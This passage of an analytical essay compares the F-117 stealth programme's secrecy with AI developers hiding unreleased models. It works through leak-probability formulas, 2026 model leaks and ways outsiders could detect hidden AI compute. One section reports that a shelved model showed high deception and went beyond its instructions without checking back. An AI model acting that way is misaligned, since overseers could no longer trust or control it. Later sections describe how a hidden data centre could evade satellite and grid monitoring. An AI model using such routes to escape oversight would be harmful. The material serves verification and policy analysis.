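A capability also stays covert only while its owner wants to keep it secret, even if nothing leaks. The Air Force could have kept refusing to confirm the F-117 after 1988, as the government did with the NRO, but it wanted to train by day and with other units.

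### How long can 2,500 people keep a secret?

Many people assume that a large group cannot keep a secret because someone will talk. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, turned this idea into a formula, mainly to test conspiracy theories such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings. Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, explains how the formula works.

Suppose that each person who knows the secret has the same small chance, $p$, of exposing it in any one year. The chance that one person does not expose it is $1-p$, and the chance that none of $N$ people does is $(1-p)^N$. The chance of at least one leak in a year is therefore

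$$φ = 1-(1-p)^N$$

Grimes uses $φ$ as the average number of leaks per year and assumes that they happen independently of one another. The chance that the secret comes out within $t$ years is then

$$L = 1-e^{-tφ}$$

Estimating $p$ is difficult. Grimes used three scandals: the National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme, PRISM; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated; and misleading forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory. He assumed that by the time each scandal became public, the chance of exposure had reached at least one half. For PRISM, he counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff over six years. This gave the lowest of his three rates, $p = 4.09 × 10^{-6}$, or one leak a year for every 245,000 people.

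For Tonopah's 2,500 people and the F-117's five unacknowledged years, the lowest rate gives

$$φ = 1-(1-0.00000409)^{2500} ≈ 0.0102$$

$$L = 1-e^{-5 × 0.0102} ≈ 0.05$$

The formula thus gives the secret a 95% chance of lasting five years. Grimes calculated that at most 2,521 people can keep a secret for five years with no more than a 5% risk of exposure, and Tonopah happened to have almost exactly that many people.

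His highest rate, from the FBI scandal, is about 60 times greater. With that rate, the chance of exposure rises from 5% to 90%.

| People who know | Exposed within five years, lowest rate | Exposed within five years, highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 5% | 90% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 99% |

The second row is probably closer to the truth for the F-117, since a few thousand people at Lockheed also had clearances. The calculation assumes that the number of people stayed the same. If that number had grown steadily from zero to 2,500 over the five years, the lowest rate would give a risk of only 2.5%.

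### Why the formula does not fit the F-117

Grimes assumes that a single leak exposes the whole secret and makes it useless. He kept this assumption in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. It makes sense for a faked Moon landing, which one convincing witness might expose. But information about the F-117 leaked bit by bit, and most of the leaks did not end the secrecy.

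The date of exposure therefore depends on the definition. If any leak counts, the program was exposed before the aircraft entered service, because Schemmer reported in August 1980 that tactical stealth aircraft were in production. Ross counts a conspiracy as exposed only once a reputable news source has affirmed it, which happened in 1986 when the Washington Post reported that stealth fighters were ready for combat. If only official acknowledgment counts, the government chose the date, November 1988.

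The Post's report of August 1986 came 34 months after the F-117 was ready for war. If that report counts as the exposure, the highest rate fits this case much better than the lowest, because the formula gives a risk over 34 months of about 73% at the highest rate and 3% at the lowest. But the aircraft's shape and performance were still secret at that point.

The four secrets about the F-117 were also known to different groups of people. Thousands of workers and airmen knew that the aircraft existed, but far fewer knew its radar cross section from every angle. A mechanic who talked could reveal the base and perhaps the shape, but not figures he had never seen. A better model would use a separate number of people and leak rate for each secret.

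The formula treats leaks as independent, but one leak can make the next more likely. For example, the unit name that officials gave out after the 1986 crash helped reporters make sense of the A-7 crash a year later. The formula also leaves out exposure by outsiders. The risk of a crash depends on how often the aircraft fly, which has little to do with how many people know about them.

### Criticisms of the leak rate

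Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that Grimes confused the size of an institution with the number of people who knew its secret. Most of the National Security Agency's 30,000 employees probably did not know about PRISM. Grimes admits this and says he chose high numbers because they produce a low leak rate, which favours the conspirators. That is reasonable if he uses the same kind of high number for the conspiracy he is testing. But most of the 2,500 people at Tonopah did know about the F-117.

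Nobody outside the NSA knows how many people knew about PRISM. If only 300 had known, the leak rate from that case would be 100 times higher, and the risk of a leak over five years from a secret shared by 2,500 people would rise from 5% to 96%.

Hagen also objects that the three scandals have little in common. The researchers at Tuskegee published their results in medical journals, so the study was hidden mainly from its victims. The philosopher M. R. X. Dentith, whom Hagen quotes, points out that none of the three whistleblowers had taken part in the conspiracy he exposed. Hagen thinks this criticism is slightly overstated, since all three worked inside the institutions involved and so were better placed than the public to find out.

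Hagen's best objection is that leaks often fail to expose anything. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, alleged that the company was giving the National Security Agency access to huge amounts of data. Two of the agency's employees, Thomas Drake and William Binney, also revealed relevant information. But the surveillance was not accepted as fact until 2013, when Edward Snowden provided documents to prove it. The F-117's history supports Hagen, since one blurred photograph from the Pentagon did more to establish that the aircraft existed than accurate newspaper reports did.

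Other critics found mistakes in the mathematics. In *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, Robbins (2017) noticed that some of Grimes's curves showed the total chance of exposure falling as conspirators died. That is impossible, since a secret that has come out cannot become secret again. Richard Tol wrote in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) that statisticians had suitable models for changing risks since 1972. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed the error by adding up the risk year by year as the number of people changes. Results for a group of constant size, such as the 5% for Tonopah, stayed the same.

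The correction left another problem in place. Grimes uses $φ$, the chance of at least one leak in a year, as the average number of leaks per year. A probability can't be greater than one, so the average in the formula can never exceed one leak a year, however many people know. By this formula, even if everyone on Earth were in on a secret, the risk of exposure would take three years to reach 95%. For 2,500 people, removing the limit hardly changes the risk at the lowest rate, but at the highest it raises the five-year risk from 90% to 95%.

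### Secrets that never came out

All three of Grimes's examples are conspiracies that failed. Hagen takes up the philosopher David Coady's argument that nobody can work out what share of secrets fail, because nobody can list the ones that are still secret.

Suppose ten secret programmes each have 1,000 members and run for five years, and three of them leak at the end. The true rate is three leaks in 50,000 person-years. A historian who knows only about the three that leaked would count three leaks in 15,000 person-years, a rate more than three times too high.

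Grimes accepts that his sample may be biased in this way but thinks his other assumptions are cautious enough to make up for it. He also says that even small conspiracies such as Watergate came out quickly, but Watergate is famous because it came out, so it belongs to the same biased sample. Counting too many conspirators makes the estimated leak rate too low, and leaving out successful secrets makes it too high. Nobody can tell whether these errors cancel out without knowing their sizes.

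The comparison cases have the same weakness, since all six eventually became public. They can show that a secret survived for a certain time without a particular condition, but not that any set of conditions is enough, because programmes that met the same conditions and leaked at once may be missing from the table. They also cannot show how long a typical secret lasts, because the best-kept secrets are missing.

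A successful secret might leave no evidence, or only evidence that outsiders can't explain. On 6 December 2019 a commercial satellite photographed about a dozen similar objects, roughly the size of fighters, in front of the old F-117 hangars at Tonopah. The War Zone's editor, Tyler Rogoway, checked hundreds of other images and found nothing like it. He suggested several kinds of secret aircraft, with unacknowledged drones among the likelier ones. The picture was too coarse to identify the objects, which may have been a hidden fleet or something quite ordinary.

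A fair test would need a list of secret programmes drawn up before anyone knew which would leak. Someone with access to the Pentagon's records could follow each programme from its start and count how many became public within five years, but outsiders can study only the programmes that have become public.

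## What have AI developers kept secret, and how did it come out?

Every AI model is secret for a while, because its developer has to train and test it before release. During that time, the developer's staff often use the model in their own work, which is called internal deployment. The AI equivalent of the F-117 would be a model that stayed in internal deployment for years while its developer declined to acknowledge it.

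The four secrets about the F-117 carry over to AI fairly well. Feasibility and possession mean much the same as they did for stealth. The design secret covers the training methods and the weights (the billions of numbers that make up the finished model). The performance secret includes how often the model fails and what each attempt costs.

The early cases come from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. In 2019 it described a text generator called GPT-2 but initially withheld the model as a precaution. It finished GPT-4 months before releasing it in March 2023. In November 2023 the press reported that OpenAI was developing reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI released the first one ten months later, in September 2024. By 2026 developers had much more specific reasons to withhold models.

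### The draft announcement of Claude Mythos

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. It describes the decision in the model's system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic first spent 24 hours checking that the model would not damage the company's computer systems, a step it had never taken before an internal launch. In later tests, Mythos found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's most recent risk report had covered no model more capable than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, so outsiders could not have learned of these abilities from it.

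The secret lasted 30 days. On 26 March, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that two security researchers had found a draft announcement of the model in a data store that anyone could search. Anthropic's website software made uploaded files public unless someone changed the setting, which exposed nearly 3,000 unpublished files. In the draft, Anthropic named the model and described it as by far the most powerful the company had developed and far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities. Anthropic closed the store and confirmed the same day that it was testing such a model.

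The secret came out through a draft advertisement, without any insider having to talk. The draft existed only because Anthropic planned to tell the public about the model, whereas the Air Force had no such draft for the F-117 in 1983.

The draft already had a publication date, and some customers were testing the model. Anthropic published the 244-page system card on 7 April, according to *Overview*, an online guide by hugobowne. The leak may therefore have brought the news forward by only 12 days.

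Anthropic then gave Mythos to a small number of partners, for defensive cybersecurity only. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, calls it the first model since GPT-2 that its developer initially withheld from the public entirely. The system card disclosed much about the model's performance but little about its design. For example, it describes the training data as "a proprietary mix" of public, private and machine-generated data.

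Five days after the Mythos leak, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*. Customers were already using the tool, so the leak exposed secrets about its design rather than its existence. The code was for the tool, not the model behind it.

### OpenAI's unreleased models

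OpenAI announced its next major model, Astra, by publishing research results that it credited to an internal version of the model. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten new results. OpenAI estimated that finding them cost about $2,000, based on the public price of another of its models. Willison (2026) discussed the results on his blog on 1 August.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 33 days later, on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Two days before the release, OpenAI had said that Astra's cybersecurity skills had reached a "critical" level and that only trusted testers would have the strongest of them at first, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported. A developer can therefore release a model while keeping one of its abilities to itself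 and a few partners.

The public learned of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI cancelled its release. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had scrapped the October launch, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. It is unclear when OpenAI finished the model, or whether its staff kept using it.

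Eight days later, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. The same model had produced the company's Navier–Stokes proof in September, so outsiders already knew that OpenAI had something unusual. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, lists what the company disclosed along with the papers:

- It gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the papers fall into 372 families of results.
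- Each result took, on average, about three hours of the computing that ChatGPT Pro uses for thinking.
- Nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent.
- Many of the proofs came in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.
- OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results.

The model produced 372 families from about 4,000 problems, or roughly one for every 11 it tried, which gave readers some idea of how often it failed. But nobody outside OpenAI could run the model to check that figure or try it on a problem of their own.

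Mathematicians had objected to this arrangement a week before. On 29 September, a group that advises on AI and mathematics, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, asked developers to stop testing hard problems on private models and to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. The group warned of a "two-tier system" in which the companies would get ahead of everyone else in the field. OpenAI said it had drawn on the group's advice and was working to release the model responsibly.

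### Weaknesses in encryption

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a discovery they had kept secret. They wrote in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models "in recent months", researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic had published similar work before. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, posted on 28 July 2026, describes two attacks that Anthropic's researchers found using Mythos, one on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. In late November the company also published research on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some newer encryption methods. It said that neither set of results affected systems in use. The December findings concerned algorithms that people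 were using, and Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the methods. They seem to have based that decision on the potential for practical harm, though they said that even these weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public.

The American government learned of the findings long before the public did. Companies and officials had been discussing them privately since the summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The public then learned of them in stages over five days.

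| Date | Who disclosed it | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December | The National Security Agency (NSA) and two other American agencies | AI companies had made discoveries that affect some encryption in use |
| 3 December | Financial Times | The companies were OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 5 December | OpenAI and Anthropic | Confirmation, and that the weaknesses do not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which should withstand quantum computers |
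| 6 December | Axios | Google had made some progress too; nobody had cracked encryption, but the companies thought they plausibly could with enough computing power |

On the first day, many readers could easily have assumed, wrongly, that the agencies meant Anthropic's lattice papers, which were only days old and had caused an argument among security experts. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, wrote that it was not clear whether the agencies meant those papers. The NSA referred to "companies" in the plural and left its lattice-based standards unchanged, and both details pointed to other research. The stealth bomber had drawn attention away from the F-117 in much the same way in 1980.

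Officials also ruled out some possibilities, as the Air Force had done after the 1986 crash. The companies excluded the post-quantum standards and the lattice papers. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the discovery was new and valid, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. His agency added that it concerned other algorithms in current use. These statements pointed to the older methods but did not identify which were affected. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to remove several common older methods, without saying that any was broken, and accepted a larger version of one of them, RSA, as a stopgap.

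Accounts differ on what the government asked the companies to do. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, summarises a New York Times report that the agency had asked both companies to stop this research, apart from a small team that would coordinate with it. VandeHei also wrote that the administration had asked for a pause, and that it was unclear whether all the companies had agreed. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reports that the NSA has since disputed such reports.

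### How long did the secrets last?

The table gives the earliest date by which each system or finding is known to have existed. It includes the F-117 for comparison, counted from the day its first unit was ready for combat.

| Case | Existed by | Outsiders learned | Who revealed it | Time hidden | What stayed secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Months before release | March 2023 at the latest | OpenAI | Months at most | Design |
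| OpenAI's reasoning models | November 2023 | November 2023 | The press | Unknown | Design |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 26 March 2026 | Anthropic, by mistake | 30 days | Design |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 August 2026 | 1 August 2026 | OpenAI | Unknown | Design |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | 28 September 2026 | Wall Street Journal | Unknown | Design, most of performance |
| Model behind the 722 papers | September 2026 | September 2026 | OpenAI | Unknown | Design |
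| Encryption weaknesses | Summer 2026, probably | 2 December 2026 | American agencies | About three to six months | Methods, algorithms affected |
| F-117 | October 1983 | August 1986 (press), November 1988 (official) | The press, then the Pentagon | 34 months, then five years | Performance, most of the design |

Only Mythos has exact dates for the start and end of its secrecy. Its 30 days are about one-sixtieth of the F-117's five years. The figure for the encryption weaknesses assumes that the private talks began between June and August and already concerned these findings. VandeHei describes general progress on the mathematics, so these weaknesses may have been found more recently. Even six months would be a tenth of the F-117's five years.

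Companies also confirmed press reports much faster than the Pentagon did. The Pentagon acknowledged the F-117 about 27 months after the Washington Post reported that stealth fighters were ready for combat. Anthropic confirmed Mythos on the day of the report, OpenAI did the same with GPT-6.1 Astra, and both confirmed the encryption findings within two days. Axios noted that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. They had to persuade investors that their businesses were growing and governments that their models were safe, and refusing to comment would not have helped with either.

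### Announcing the result and keeping the method

In its mathematics papers and the December statement, OpenAI published what a model had achieved but kept the model itself internal. It had done the same earlier with a physics formula, which one of its public models suggested and an internal model proved, according to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*.

Harold Brown also announced a result without the method in 1980, but he did not disclose the F-117 itself. A company that publishes a result from an internal model reveals both that such a model is possible and that the company has one, while keeping the design secret.

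The two kinds of announcement also differ in how much outsiders have to take on trust. Brown offered only his word. A mathematician who distrusts OpenAI completely can still accept a proof in Lean, because a computer can check it without access to the model. The proof cannot show how OpenAI trained the model, how many attempts failed or how much people helped. The advisory group asked for prompts and costs to fill part of that gap.

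The encryption announcement is closer to Brown's, since the companies published nothing an outsider could check. They even withheld the dates of their discoveries, without explaining why. A date might help a rival work out which generation of model can find the same weaknesses.

It is also open to the objection that Brown's critics raised. A foreign laboratory that had doubted whether AI could find such weaknesses now has official confirmation that it can, and can devote computing power to the search with more confidence. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. The companies had already argued that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such work, and two of them found weaknesses separately, which supports their argument.

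They also had a reason to speak that Brown lacked. The American public did not have to do anything about stealth, but banks, websites and software companies have to replace their own encryption, and they will not do it urgently without a warning. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own deadline up from several years away to the first half of 2027.

The gap between giving up feasibility and admitting possession was eight years for stealth and three days for the encryption findings.

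### The cases that are missing

The table cannot include systems that are still hidden, and there is some evidence that it is incomplete. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He does not name them, so they may include models in the table or models unknown outside the companies and the government. He also writes that some of the best tools at the NSA's headquarters have long been highly classified. If any of those is an advanced AI system, it is missing from the table too.

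The short times could reflect how new the models are, as well as poor secrecy. By early December 2026, a model that went into internal use on 24 February 2026 could have been hidden for at most nine and a half months, however well its developer guarded it. To match the F-117's five years by then, a system would need to have been in use since late 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If another developer started using a model on the same day as Anthropic and planned to hide it for as long as the Air Force hid the F-117, it would still have more than four years to go.

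## Could an AI capability be used for years without being acknowledged?

A government could probably use an AI system for years without admitting it had one. A company that sells AI to the public would find this much harder. Neither could easily stay ahead of its rivals for that long, because AI developers catch up with one another far faster than other countries caught up with stealth.

The answer also depends on what the owner wants to hide. The F-117 shows that a government can hide its possession of a working aircraft for five years, and much of the design for longer. It is not evidence that anyone can hide for years that a technology is feasible, because the Pentagon announced in 1980 that stealth worked.

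Feasibility is usually the hardest of these to hide in AI. Public models keep improving, so outsiders already expect that a better one exists somewhere. A developer can hide feasibility only if its model can do something that outsiders doubt is possible or have not thought of. The encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 came close to being such a secret. Bletchley Park is a better precedent for this than the F-117, because the Germans did not believe that anyone could read Enigma quickly.

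### Nine conditions and three kinds of owner

The table applies the nine conditions from the F-117 to three owners: a company that builds a model for its own use, a government project with its own staff and computers, and a company that builds a secret system for a government while selling other models to the public. Lockheed was in roughly the same position as the third owner.

| Condition | Company | Government project | Company working for a government |
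|---|---|---|---|
| No need for publicity | Fails | Holds | Holds for the secret system |
| Few people know | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Closed sites | Holds if only staff use it | Holds | Holds |
| Enforced silence | Partly holds | Holds | Holds |
| Press restraint | Fails | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Value without use | Holds | Holds, except for attacks | Holds, except for attacks |
| No identifying traces | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
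| Plausible cover | Holds | Partly holds | Holds |
| Slow rivals | Fails | Probably fails | Probably fails |

A company needs customers, investors and recruits, and it attracts them by showing what it can do. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2017 paper about openness in general, the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that researchers like to publish because it builds their reputation, so a secretive company has a harder time hiring the best of them. A company could still sell an older model and keep a better one for itself, as developers already do for a few months. Commercial pressure would work against doing this for several years, since rivals would be selling models as good as the hidden one. A government can use taxes to pay for a secret project, whether it runs the project itself or contracts a company to do it.

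An AI project can involve far fewer people than the 2,500 at Tonopah. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects that only a few teams, the company's leaders and its security staff would know what the latest systems could do. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He also expects the project to need fewer people as AI takes over much of the research. If 50 people knew, Grimes's formula at its highest leak rate would give a 6% chance of exposure in five years, compared with 90% for 2,500 people. The leak rate is uncertain, but a secret is clearly less likely to get out when fewer people know it.

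Restricting access to the site is also easier for an AI model. Anyone who saw an F-117 learned its shape, but a visitor who saw the servers running a model would not learn what it can do. People learn that by using the model or reading its output, so the owner mainly has to keep out customers and outside testers.

Companies have weaker means than governments of keeping insiders quiet. A company can dismiss or sue an employee who talks, while a government can also prosecute. Company employees risk prosecution too if they work on a classified contract, as Lockheed's did. Staff often move between AI companies, and Bostrom names the movement of staff and interns as an important way for ideas to spread. Legal duties to report to regulators make a company's secret even less secure.

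The owner of a secret AI capability cannot rely on the press to hold back a story about it. A government could refuse to comment, as the Pentagon did about the F-117, but a company under pressure from investors and regulators would find that harder.

AI's greatest advantage over the F-117 is that it can do useful work every day without leaving the building. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the most advanced future systems will first be deployed inside the companies that develop them. A hidden model could write software, design experiments or help to build its successor. According to Bostrom, whoever first knows that an important technology has become feasible can also trade on that knowledge. A government would find it harder to hide AI that it used for attacks, since every attack leaves the victim with something to investigate.

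A company's public models also provide good cover. The same engineers, chips and buildings can serve customers and run a hidden model, so the public business explains everything outsiders see. The F-117 unit had to acquire old A-7s as cover. A government project with its own large data centre would be harder to explain, although the government could truthfully say that the computers process intelligence.

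The remaining two conditions, identifying traces and slow rivals, depend on what outsiders can observe and how quickly they can catch up.

### What satellite pictures reveal

A large AI data centre is much harder to hide than a stealth fighter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, searches for these data centres in news reports, building permits and satellite pictures. According to its *Methodology*, the combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation distinguishes an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory.

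The cooling equipment is the most informative, because the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and measure their fans. From this they estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and then how much power the computers can use:

$$\text{computing power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} × \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

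The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies. Analysts divide the result by the power each chip needs, including its share of server and network equipment, to get the number of chips. They usually cannot see which chips are inside, so they infer the type from what the owner has recently bought. Epoch AI estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. In one larger error, it mistook air-cooled equipment at a Microsoft site for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a building far too small to use that much.

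*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applies this method to a site in Inner Mongolia. Satellite pictures showed three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded one zone because it had too little cooling equipment to be likely to hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other zones could supply 286 megawatts to their computers. Water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured "ghosts" around the fans, caused by movement, suggested that buildings were in operation. From the power estimate and Huawei's chip sales, Cottier and Bye concluded that about 113,000 Huawei chips were running there.

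They convert this into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, to compare it with American sites. The table also includes Epoch AI's figures for the two largest American sites, each the largest by a different measure.

| Site | Owner | Power for computers | Computing capacity in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
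| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 286 MW, including one building not yet running | 81,000 (likely range 36,000 to 141,000) |

Outsiders can therefore tell that Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, but they cannot tell what either site's software can do. The fans would turn in much the same way whether the chips were being used to answer customers' questions, train a new model or run an unannounced one. Epoch AI often cannot even find out which company is using a site, because developers rent computing capacity under secret agreements.

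Better software also lets the same building do more. The cost of reaching a particular score on an AI test has fallen about 13-fold a year, much faster than the price of computing itself. A site could therefore become far more capable in a year while looking the same in pictures. An error of 1.4 times in the power estimate is small by comparison.

The hangars at Tonopah could likewise reveal more about how many F-117s there were than about their performance. But the hangars looked suspicious in an empty desert, whereas people expect a large AI company to have data centres.

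### How small could a hidden site be?

An owner without that excuse could use a smaller site. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how inspectors might enforce an international agreement on AI, concludes that satellites reliably reveal sites above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A site below that threshold would have less than 1% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. It could not train a model to compete with the largest companies' models, but it could probably run an already trained one for a modest number of users.

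The limit will also allow more computing over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the growth in chip performance per watt at about 1.6 times a year. If that continues for five years, a 10-megawatt site will hold roughly ten times as much computing capacity as it does today.

Even some large sites are missing from public lists. Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a likely range of 30% to 79%. Many of Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet each can house tens of thousands of chips. China is especially difficult to survey. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found that published estimates of the country's data centre capacity differed by a factor of 15. The paper's own estimate, based on more than 1,000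 facilities, was over 24 gigawatts.

Analysts can also look for unexplained demand on the electricity grid, but a government could generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, about as much as the Horinger site needs. An owner could also build underground, where surveys might detect the construction but not show that it was a data centre. Or it could spread the training of a model over many small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that inspections will become harder as this method improves, so its proposals combine satellite and infrared images with suppliers' records and visits to suspicious sites.

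### Chips, staff and stolen files

Investigators can also track advanced AI chips, because a few companies control the most important steps in making them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the chips, three firms make the fast memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the necessary lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think this concentration would make it practical to track every new chip under an international agreement.

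Nobody tracks all the advanced AI chips that exist. In one count of 20.2 million, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to a particular company. Another 1.1 million were in China, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller or unknown owners. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers took $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips, ten times as many as a 10-megawatt site would need.

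A company that already owns chips doesn't need to hide its purchases. Investors know that it spends billions of dollars on computing, so it only has to keep secret what it uses some of the machines for. The agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten studied would address this by putting cameras and measuring devices in data centres and rerunning declared jobs to check the results. No inspector does this to a company today. Without an agreement, outsiders can mostly gather evidence about how much computing capacity exists, which a company has the least need to hide.

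*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that a data centre involves researchers, operators, cooling technicians and hardware sellers, any of whom could tell investigators about an undeclared site. But a cooling technician would not know what the models could do, and the researchers and managers who did know would be a much smaller group.

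Researchers' career changes might reveal a hidden AI capability. If a dozen well-known specialists stopped publishing and joined an agency that would not describe their work, rivals would have reason to wonder why. Bostrom notes that attempts at secrecy sometimes only attract attention. Yet of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six included satellite surveillance and only two included monitoring where AI researchers work. Such changes are weak evidence in any case, because researchers also stop publishing when a company tightens its ordinary commercial secrecy.

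Intruders are a greater danger to the secret than satellites. Someone who stole the F-117's blueprints would still have needed years to build one, but anyone who stole a model's weights could run the model if they had enough chips. A single theft could therefore reveal that the capability exists, how it is designed and how well it performs. The public might still not find out, because a foreign intelligence service that copied the model would gain more by using it quietly than by exposing it.

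Unusual results are the last kind of trace. A company that suddenly produced hundreds of mathematical proofs would have to explain them, as OpenAI did. Smaller results are easier to pass off as the work of talented staff or a public model. This gets easier as public models improve, because impressive work surprises outsiders less.

### How cheap would the capability become?

An owner might escape detection for five years and still lose its advantage, because rivals could develop the same capability themselves. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the lowest price at which any available model could reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The price fell 13-fold a year on average. The cost of answering doctoral-level science questions with 75% accuracy fell from 30 cents a question in January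 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

If a capability costs $C_0$ today and its cost falls 13-fold every year, its cost after $t$ years is

$$C_t = \frac{C_0}{13^t}$$

If the cost of a task falls 13-fold each year, it falls by a factor of $13^5 = 371{,}293$ over five years, the length of time the F-117 was operated without being acknowledged. A task that cost $1 million when the owner began to hide its system would cost $2.69 at the end. Almost anyone could then afford a capability that only the richest organisations could afford at first.

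However, a steady 13-fold fall is probably too fast for any one capability. Roodman and Bye found that the price falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year after two years. Other measurements also differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate of 3.23-fold a year for problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest. The table shows how much the choice of rate matters.

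| Assumed fall in cost | Reduction after five years | Final cost of a $1 million task |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold every year | 371,000-fold | $2.69 |
| Slowing smoothly from 75-fold to 4.7-fold a year over two years, then 4.7-fold | 37,000-fold | $27 |
| 4.7-fold every year | 2,300-fold | $436 |
| 3.23-fold every year | 350-fold | $2,840 |

All four assumptions make the task far cheaper, but there are larger problems with applying them to a secret:

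- The figures give the price of running a model after someone has developed it. They leave out the cost of inventing the method and training the model, which a rival starting from nothing would have to pay.
- Companies had released all the models in the data, so competitors could test them, and learn from published research. A hidden model would give rivals much less help.
- Test questions are easier to measure than real work. A reader of the article, who signed as Mira, commented that finished work also needs retries and human checks, whose cost probably falls more slowly.
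- Prices can fall without any technical progress. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge extra for a new capability until competitors arrive, and another reader, Nils Lehr, noted that companies may be selling at a loss.
- The trend may slow down or stop in the next five years.

The calculation therefore cannot be used to predict when a rival will reach a hidden capability, but it does show that high running costs will not keep rivals away for long. The record of public models supports this. In a review of its 2025 findings, Epoch AI reported that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the leading models. By comparison, Russia and China took more than 30 years to field stealth aircraft of their own.

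A shortage of chips could slow some rivals. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 25 times less total computing capacity than Nvidia. But if the cost of a capability falls 13-fold a year, it falls 25-fold in about 15 months. At 4.7-fold a year, that takes just over two years. A shortage of this size would therefore delay a Chinese rival in running the same capability, but probably not by five years.

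A hidden AI model is more likely to become obsolete than to stay secret and valuable for five years. The F-117 was still the only aircraft of its kind in 1988, but the owner of a hidden model would have to replace it with a better one every year or so and keep each replacement secret too.

### Would a company keep its best AI to itself?

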